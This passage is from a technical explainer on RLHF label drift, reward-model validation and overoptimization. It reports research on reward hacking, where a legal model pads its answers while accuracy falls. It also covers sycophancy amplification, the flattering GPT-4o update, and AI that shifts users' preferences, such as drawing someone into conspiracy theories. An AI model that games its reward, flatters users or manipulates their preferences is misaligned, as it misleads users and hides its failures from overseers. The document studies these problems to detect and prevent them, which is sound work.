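Suppose a rater's severity was 0.2 last week, and this week's few labels alone give an estimate of 1.0, with a standard error of 0.4. If the rater normally drifts little (σ = 0.15), the combined estimate for this week is about 0.3. If σ is 0.6, it is about 0.75. Uto found that using the previous period this way makes the estimates more accurate. But when labels are scarce, the model can understate a sudden change, such as one caused by new instructions.

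Severity can also change from one item to the next. In the October 2026 *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model*, part of a rater's severity depends on the item they rated just before:

severity toward this item ~ Normal(ρ × quality of the previous item, ω)

Here ω is how much the rater's severity varies from item to item for other reasons. If ρ is positive, the rater tends to be stricter after a good item.

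In chatbot training, this could make an improvement in responses look like rater drift. If ρ is 0.3 and the average quality of responses rises by 1, the rater's average severity rises by 0.3. The chance of passing an unchanged anchor of quality 0.5 then falls from 62% to 55%, only because the responses before it are better. A team can reduce this effect by surrounding its anchors with responses of similar quality each time.

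The model also allows for raters getting better or worse at telling items apart during a session. In data from 100 people who each rated 10 odors for pleasantness, warmth, familiarity and edibility, it put the raters' ability to distinguish the odors at about 0.86 for the first odor, on a scale where 1 is average. Their ability rose to about 1.10 around the eighth or ninth odor, then fell to 1.05. A team using anchors could therefore include a few warm-up items first, or at least keep the anchors in the same position in each session.

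Order effects in the odor data were modest overall. Adding them to the model improved its predictive fit score, on which lower is better, from 9,660 to 9,646. Letting raters be strict about particular odors, and making a similar allowance for the four questions, had already improved the score by about 1,500. Estimates of ρ for individual raters were also very uncertain because each person rated only ten odors.

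These models still need items in common, so the odor study included the same two odors in every set to link the ratings.

### Relabeling, adjusting and discounting old data

Once a team knows that its standard has changed, it can relabel old data, adjust for the change or give old labels less weight.

Relabeling makes the most sense when the team has changed a rule and knows which items the change affects. If ratings of its anchor items have shifted only on borderline cases, the team can relabel the borderline items and keep the other labels. At $0.50 per rating, relabeling 10,000 borderline items from a set of 50,000 would cost $5,000, compared with $25,000 for the full set.

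Adjusting is cheaper when the shift is uniform. The team can add a term for the period to the model that learns the labels:

P(labeled harmful) = σ(h + c)

Here σ is the logistic function, h is the harm score of the response, and c is 0 for January's labels and −0.6 for June's. Because c accounts for the shift between the two periods, the harm scores stay on January's scale. If the public's standard really has changed, the team can adjust the scores to the new standard by keeping c at −0.6 when it uses them.

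Pairwise comparisons don't need this correction because general strictness cancels out, but a change in taste can still affect them. If raters have come to dislike long answers, for example, the team would need to estimate the effect of length separately for each period.

Discounting gives every label less weight as it ages. Son and colleagues apply it to direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They multiply the penalty for each comparison by

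γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the period in which the rater made the comparison, T is the present period, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The newest labels, from period T − 1, keep their full weight. In some of their experiments γ was 0.95, which leaves a label that is 20 periods older with 0.95²⁰ = 36% of its weight. The weight halves about every 13.5 periods, so it takes about three months if a period is a week, and over a year if it is a month.

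Son and colleagues tested discounting older comparisons only on simulated drift. In one experiment, one existing reward model labeled the earlier comparisons and another labeled the later ones. When the switch came late and most of the labels flipped, discounting improved accuracy on the new preferences by as much as 20%. In another experiment, the labels shifted gradually from American opinions to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference.

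Son and colleagues also found that discounting didn't reduce accuracy when preferences stayed the same, even though it always gives up some information in that case. The effective number of labels is (Σw)² / Σw², where w is the weight of each label. If a team collects the same number of labels in each of 100 periods, a discount factor γ of 0.95 leaves the equivalent of about 39 periods. Son and colleagues used 10,000 comparisons, so about 3,900 effective comparisons remained, which may have been enough for the model to learn the preferences.

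A project with few labels on a specialized subject could lose more. If experts supplied 500 labels about drug doses 60 periods ago, those labels now have as much weight as 23 new ones, even if the safe doses haven't changed. Using a different γ for each topic would avoid this.

A sliding window is a harsher alternative to discounting that drops all labels older than a certain age. In a simulation where preferences had been stable for the last third of the data, a window of about that length worked well, but longer windows included outdated labels. To choose the length, a team would need to know roughly when the change had ended. Discounting was less sensitive to its setting, with accuracy above 80% for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97.

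As a rough guide from the theory, 1 − γ should grow with the square root of the total drift if other conditions are fixed. If γ = 0.95 suits one project, another with four times as much drift should use about 0.90.

If preferences are stable but raters have become careless, discounting older labels gives more weight to the careless ones. A team should therefore compare its anchors with outside evidence before it starts discounting.

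### Preferences that the system changes

A survey of users may confirm that their preferences have changed without showing that the chatbot caused the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. It isn't obvious whether the assistant should respect her earlier decision or her present one. The choice is even harder if the assistant has learned that soothing her worries about her health makes her more satisfied than encouraging her to eat well.

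Carroll and colleagues write the value of each step as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, including their preferences and beliefs. The AI's actions can change θ, so anyone adding up the value of a series of steps has to choose which θ to use for each one.

In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob, who values this at −100 at first and at +100 once he has become a conspiracy theorist. If the AI scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, the running total is −100, then 0, then 100, so it will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead. It will never convert him if it scores every step by his original preferences.

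But original preferences aren't always a safe choice. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, an AI acting on them will try to keep him that way, and to draw him back if he begins to have doubts. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining may not fix it, because Bob will express the same preferences again.

Following a person's original preferences can also make them miserable. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An AI that follows his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

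The table summarizes eight answers to the question of whose preferences should count.

| Whose preferences count | Argument for it | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person at each moment | They are the one living through that moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Ignores their objections to being changed |
| The person at the start | Seems to remove the reason to change them | Can lock in early preferences |
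| The person they would have become without the AI | Leaves room for natural growth | Gives up on helping them do better than that |
| The person at each moment, with any influence forbidden | Rules out manipulation | May leave the AI almost nothing it can do |
| The person now, looking only one step ahead | The AI can't plan to change them for later gain | Quick tricks such as clickbait can still pay |
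| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Provides a clear standard | Someone has to choose it |
| Every version of the person who could result | No version is worse off than without the AI | Often allows only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF for chatbots resembles the second row, because raters judge a response after reading it. A response can then earn reward by persuading or flattering the rater. Son and colleagues give the newest labels the most weight, and they compare their method to two other rows. The method treats present preferences as correct, but those preferences will be in the past by the time people use the trained model.

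The case for later preferences is strongest when people have learned something. A student who comes to enjoy difficult books, for example, shouldn't be bound by an earlier dislike of them. We have the most reason to favor earlier preferences when people saw the change coming and tried to prevent it, as Alice did. We can't distinguish these cases by the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues point out that the AI's influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same numbers as Bob's.

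A company can at least measure how much its chatbot changes users' preferences. It could give a random half of new users access right away and the other half six months later, and survey both groups before and after those six months. Suppose the share who want blunt criticism falls from 40% to 25% among those with access and from 40% to 35% among those without. The chatbot then accounts for about 10 points of the 15-point fall. If the company instead discounts its old labels and retrains on the new ones, it will adapt to the whole 15-point fall, including the part the chatbot caused.

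## Checking the learned reward against independent evidence

After deciding which labels to keep, a team still has to check the reward model it trains on them. The usual check is to set some labels aside, train on the rest and count how often the reward model predicts the raters' choices. A low score shows that the model has learned too little from the labels, but the model can score well even if the training and held-out labels share a bias.

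### Why held-out accuracy can mislead

Suppose raters compare pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. The correct answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half. Raters choose it 90% of the time when it is longer but only 40% of the time when it is shorter. The table compares two reward models with a second rater from the same pool.

| | Matches a held-out label | Picks the correct answer |
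|---|---|---|
| Model that always prefers the longer answer | 75% | 50% |
| Model that always prefers the correct answer | 65% | 100% |
| Second rater | 67% | 65% |

Judged by held-out accuracy, the model that ignores correctness wins by ten points.

*From Approximation to Emergence* points out that a learned reward can have high average accuracy on held-out data and still fail systematically on some kinds of prompts or for a minority of raters. Reporting accuracy separately for each group can reveal these failures, but not a bias that every group shares.

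To find a shared bias, the team needs evidence whose errors differ from the raters' errors.

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Verified facts | Run the code, or look up the drug dose | Many good qualities have no answer key |
| Expert review | A dermatologist reviews answers about moles | Experts disagree, and may share raters' taste in style |
| Later outcomes | Ask users a week later whether the repair worked | Slow, and other things affect the outcome |
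| Labels from another method | New raters compare plain-text answers of equal length | Some biases may carry over |

*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model whose accuracy, measured against an answer key, fell by 43 percentage points during training. Of 320 test examples, 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. The answers meanwhile grew by 86 words on average and gained citations and legal jargon. Anyone who watched only the training reward would have missed the early decline and thought the model was improving. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%.

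### How training amplifies a bias

The ideal policy weights each response by e^(r/λ). If a feature adds b to the reward, and responses with and without it otherwise score alike, then

new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(b/λ)

Suppose bold text appears in 30% of outputs, adds no quality and earns 0.3 extra reward. Its starting odds are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43.

| Penalty strength λ | Odds multiplied by | Outputs with bold text |
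|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.35 | 37% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 90% |

A bonus of 0.3 means that raters choose the bold version of two equally good responses 57% of the time. A team could easily overlook such a slight preference in its labels, yet at λ = 0.1 the preference leads the policy to use bold text in nine outputs out of ten. A stronger penalty would limit this effect, but it would also limit real improvements, because it applies to every change in the policy.

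Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze the same mechanism for agreement with a user's false belief. They prove that, for any behavior and any prompt,

change in frequency = Cov(behavior, e^(r/λ)) / average of e^(r/λ)

The covariance and the average are both taken over the starting model's responses. Training therefore makes a behavior more common exactly when responses that show it get a larger average weight than responses that don't.

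When the penalty strength λ is large, training changes a behavior's frequency by roughly p(1 − p) × gap / λ, where p is the starting frequency and the gap is how much higher the average reward is with the behavior than without it. If a model almost never agrees with false beliefs, p(1 − p) is near zero, so light training hardly changes how often it agrees with them.

When the penalty is weak, average rewards can wrongly predict whether training will increase or reduce a behavior. In an invented example, the starting model agrees with a false belief in 30% of its responses to a prompt and corrects it in the rest. Every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing responses, 95% score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually charming, score 2. Corrections score 0.9 higher on average, and training at λ = 1 cuts agreement from 30% to 17%. But agreement rises to 38% at λ = 0.3 and to over 99% at λ = 0.1,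 because a weaker penalty lets training favor the few responses that score 2. A team that tested only the model trained at λ = 1 would conclude that its reward discouraged sycophancy.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the reward gap to the labels. If raters' preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when the average log odds of raters choosing agreement are positive. Agreement can therefore win most of the votes and still have the lower average reward. Suppose raters prefer agreement 60% of the time in each of nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, where the agreeing response is dangerous. They choose agreement 54% of the time overall, but the average log odds are −0.09, so correction has a slightly higher average reward.

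Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake higher than a correction. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and for each question had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions.

They then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward, a method called best-of-N. As the number of candidates grew, the chosen response became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favored agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The overall effect of training therefore depends on the mix of prompts, which may help explain why Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons.

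One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps such agreement from rising above its starting level. In the charming-responses example, that penalty is 0.11 at λ = 0.3. For the bold text, the same method gives a penalty of 0.3, which cancels the bonus. But the team would need software that reliably detects agreement, and the policy could learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, for example by endorsing a false belief through selective framing.

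They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the prompt rates the response, because that person is more likely to share the prompt's mistake. Nobody has tested this, but it would apply to ratings collected through thumbs-up buttons.

### When more training makes a model worse

A reward model can also be wrong about responses unlike those in its training data, and a policy in training tends to find such responses. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They couldn't ask people to judge every stage of training, so they used a "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, and trained policies to score well on the proxy. They could then score any policy with both reward models.

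The gold score rose at first and then fell, even as the proxy score kept climbing. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed the formula

R = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy's size and data. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gold score peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to its starting value at d = 7.4. For any positive α and β, the value of d at the peak is 37% of the value at which the gold score returns to its starting value.

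Gao and colleagues found that penalizing KL divergence didn't measurably improve the gold score a policy reached at a given divergence from the initial policy. In their experiments, the penalty therefore offered no measurable advantage over stopping training earlier.

Later work found the same rise and fall in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the same formula fitted. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model can slow the decline, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each round brings a smaller gain than the last.

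Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a team can safely train with a given amount of data. They found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with

√(the smaller of log M and K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the team allows. Once K exceeds about log M, further training brings no gain and risks a decline. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. It implies that ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3. Going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would increase the achievable improvement by about 11%.

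In all these experiments, the gold standard is correct by definition. Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues measured how much a proxy loses when it learns from a limited number of labels, not whether the labels were valid. If the gold model scored long answers higher, a policy that padded its answers would raise its gold score, and the graph would show no decline. Adding comparisons from the same biased source would make the policy better at satisfying that bias.

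### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

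The update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and recent data, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weights can have this effect. The numbers in this example are invented because OpenAI hasn't published its weights. Suppose the main signal scores flattery at −0.2 and the thumbs signal scores it at +0.5. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the combined reward for flattery is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06. At 40%, it is +0.08. If 30% of responses are flattering before training and λ = 0.1, training lowers that share to 19% with the 20% weight and raises it to 49% with the 40% weight.

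OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about the model's behavior before the launch:

- Its offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy.
- In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new version.
- Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. They hadn't been asked to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

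OpenAI launched because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was poor evidence against sycophancy because it measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback OpenAI had added to training. If flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings, it raises both the training reward and the trial results. The testers applied a different standard, based on OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave.

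OpenAI's testers had doubts about an update that turned out badly. This one episode can't show how reliable their impressions are, because the company doesn't report how often testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out well.

The rollout ended on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

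OpenAI then said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat problems with personality, reliability, hallucination and deception as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try updates early and comment on them. In its first account, it said it would weight long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. That would add evidence from later outcomes, but users can stay satisfied for a long time with advice that harms them.

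OpenAI hasn't published a test of the same update without the thumbs signal, so outsiders can't tell how much that signal contributed.

### AI answers and real votes

Labels can also disagree with behavior outside the rating task. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, compared what AI models treat as an engaging answer with the answers people voted for. They collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. Because popular questions attract more votes, they ranked each answer only against others to the same question. They then sorted the answers into four levels of engagement and asked AI models to write answers aimed at each level.

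An AI model scored all the answers for logic, emotional appeal and expressive style. The researchers used these scores to train two predictors of engagement, one on the AI-written answers and the other on the real ones. The table shows how well the predicted levels matched the actual or intended ones, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Predictor learned from | Tested on | Rank correlation |
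|---|---|---|
| AI answers | AI answers | 0.95 |
| Real answers | AI answers | 0.76 |
| AI answers | Real answers | −0.07 |

The predictor trained on AI answers was almost perfect on other AI answers but useless on real ones. Answers that AI models wrote to increase engagement contained more claims, evidence and explicit reasoning. Real votes were more associated with emotion and style, and had a weak negative association with explicit logic. Four AI judges that ranked the real answers directly did little better, with average correlations between −0.13 and 0.18.

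Zhang and colleagues also had 100 people compare AI answers with matched real ones. They thought the real answer looked more human in 93% of 134 comparisons, but preferred the AI answer in 60%. After a revision that removed excess explanation, they preferred the AI answer in 67% of 132 comparisons, although the increase from 60% could be due to chance. Asking both questions on the same screen may have influenced their choices.

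AI answers can win side-by-side comparisons even though AI models are poor at predicting votes. Votes aren't necessarily a better measure of quality, because an early or funny answer can collect votes without being accurate, and voters choose which answers to read. But a team that wants to predict votes shouldn't assume that pairwise preferences or AI judges measure the same thing.

### What reward-model benchmarks predict

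Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such scores predict useful behavior. Its benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one good response and three bad ones. Many of the labels come from checks of accuracy or instruction following rather than from raters' preferences.

Researchers first used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses on tests of mathematics, coding and other skills. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The researchers then used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, starting from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. Very weak reward models generally produced worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, which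 scored around 60. Some of the top scorers on the benchmark barely improved the policy because they had been built from a different model than the policy or had learned from different prompts.

Best-of-N is an easier test for a reward model than full training, because the reward model chooses among ordinary responses from a fixed model, while in full training the policy keeps producing new kinds of responses. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good benchmark score is necessary for RLHF but not sufficient. Nvidia's HelpSteer2 reward models differed by only about a point on the original RewardBench, so their scores are weak evidence about the policies they would produce.

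In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) took two AI judges that explain their choices and used each to train the same starting model.

| | Qwen3-14B | RRM-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choices on HelpSteer3 | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Correct choices on RewardBench 2 | 87.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct choices with a wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | 40.0% | 59.0% |
| Correct choices with a wrong reason, RewardBench 2 | 20.1% | 36.7% |
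| Policy trained on its verdicts | Kept improving | Collapsed |

The reward rose steadily in both runs. Lai and colleagues give an example of a judge preferring the better response for the wrong reason. A user froze during a presentation, and the better response comforts them, but the judge prefers it because it has a bulleted list. A policy trained by that judge could learn to add lists.

Across the models tested, accuracy correlated with the quality of the trained policy at only 0.22 to 0.38. A stricter score, which counted a choice as correct only if the reason was also right, correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

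These correlations come from only about seven models, so a correlation of 0.37 has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.9 and can't establish that accuracy is a poor predictor. The stricter score has better support, since its interval stays above 0.5 on all three benchmarks. But for two of the three benchmarks, Gemini-3-Pro wrote the reference reason after seeing the correct label. If raters had picked a response for its length, Gemini would have supplied a plausible reason for their choice, and the check would have hidden the bias.

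Measuring a judge's accuracy can also miss a simpler problem, which is that its scores may barely differ between responses. Some training methods generate several responses to a prompt and reward the ones that score above the others. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge that was accurate on a fixed test but gave nearly the same high reward to every response in a group, which left the policy little to learn from. A smaller judge whose scores varied more produced the best policy.

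Newer benchmarks are designed to better predict the quality of policies trained with a reward model. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), for example, reports a higher correlation with policy quality than other benchmarks. A more direct test is to train a small policy with each candidate reward model and check its outputs against facts, expert judgments or later outcomes. This takes more work than running a benchmark, but it checks the responses the policy learns to produce.

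### AI judges as raters

Teams increasingly use AI judges to supply rewards and to evaluate the results. An AI judge doesn't get tired, but it can be unreliable, too harsh or biased, and it can change when its developer updates it.

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test of whether an AI can replace human raters. At least three people and the AI label the same 50 to 100 items. The test sets aside one person at a time and checks whether the AI matches the remaining people about as well as that person does. It also yields an "advantage probability", the chance that the AI's label matches the remaining people's labels at least as well as a random rater's does.

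On nine of ten datasets, at least one AI model passed. But Calderon and colleagues tried six models and four ways of prompting them, so this doesn't mean that any particular combination would usually pass. A team has to test the exact model and prompt it plans to use.

An AI judge should also give the same verdict when it sees the same pair again. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare 29 pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict on that pair. Two randomly chosen verdicts on the same pair would disagree more often, up to about 24% of the time if ties are rare.

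The instability varied between pairs. Each judge was completely consistent on at least eight pairs, but on eight others more than 20% of its verdicts went against its own majority. The pairs were chosen to be close in quality, so verdicts on ordinary pairs may be steadier. Newer models may also behave differently. Rewording the instructions changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested.

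Yagubyan found that a majority of 11 verdicts matched the majority of all 50 about 95% of the time. Eleven verdicts are therefore reasonable for getting a stable answer from these judges on close pairs, though that answer may still be wrong.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested a wider range of problems. Twelve AI judges scored 2,377 student essays in Portuguese and English, at least three times each. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and most of the analysis before collecting the scores, which reduces the risk of reporting only the interesting results.

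On the Portuguese essays, which are scored out of 1,000, the strictest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on average, but their correlations with human scores were almost the same, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, since subtracting 200 points from every score leaves it unchanged. Severity still matters if a team releases only responses that score above 700.

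Scores also shifted in all five comparisons where a newer judge model replaced an older one, by as much as 133 points. A team that switched judges partway through a project could mistake such a shift for a change in its policy. One judge also became unavailable during the study when its provider retired it.

The evidence on the halo effect is less clear. A first comparison suggested that AI judges' component scores influenced one another at least as much as trained people's did. Sunkavalli compared the two groups on the same scoring scheme and found no credible sign that the halo effect was stronger in AI judges. Asking for each component in a separate request cut the AI judges' halo effect in half.

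Repeating the scoring once was enough to make most judges' scores stable, but on most of the tests it didn't make them as accurate as a second trained person. Calibration against human scores worked better. Using 30 to 100 essays that people had also scored, Sunkavalli could remove most of the error that calibration can correct. In the worst case, this cut the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. Rescoring a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five changes in judge version, and detecting the smallest would have taken about 100 essays. A team can rescore its anchor items in the same way, and should record the judge's exact version with every score.

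These results are about student essays. Calibration against human scores can show that a judge is as strict as people are, and the alternative annotator test can show that it is a fair substitute for another rater from the same pool, but neither can show that the people were right. In the example at the start of this section, the judge that always prefers the longer answer matches raters 75% of the time, more often than they match one another, while the judge that is always correct matches them only 65% of the time. To tell which judge to trust, the team needs pairs with verified answers, including plenty in which the correct answer is the shorter one.
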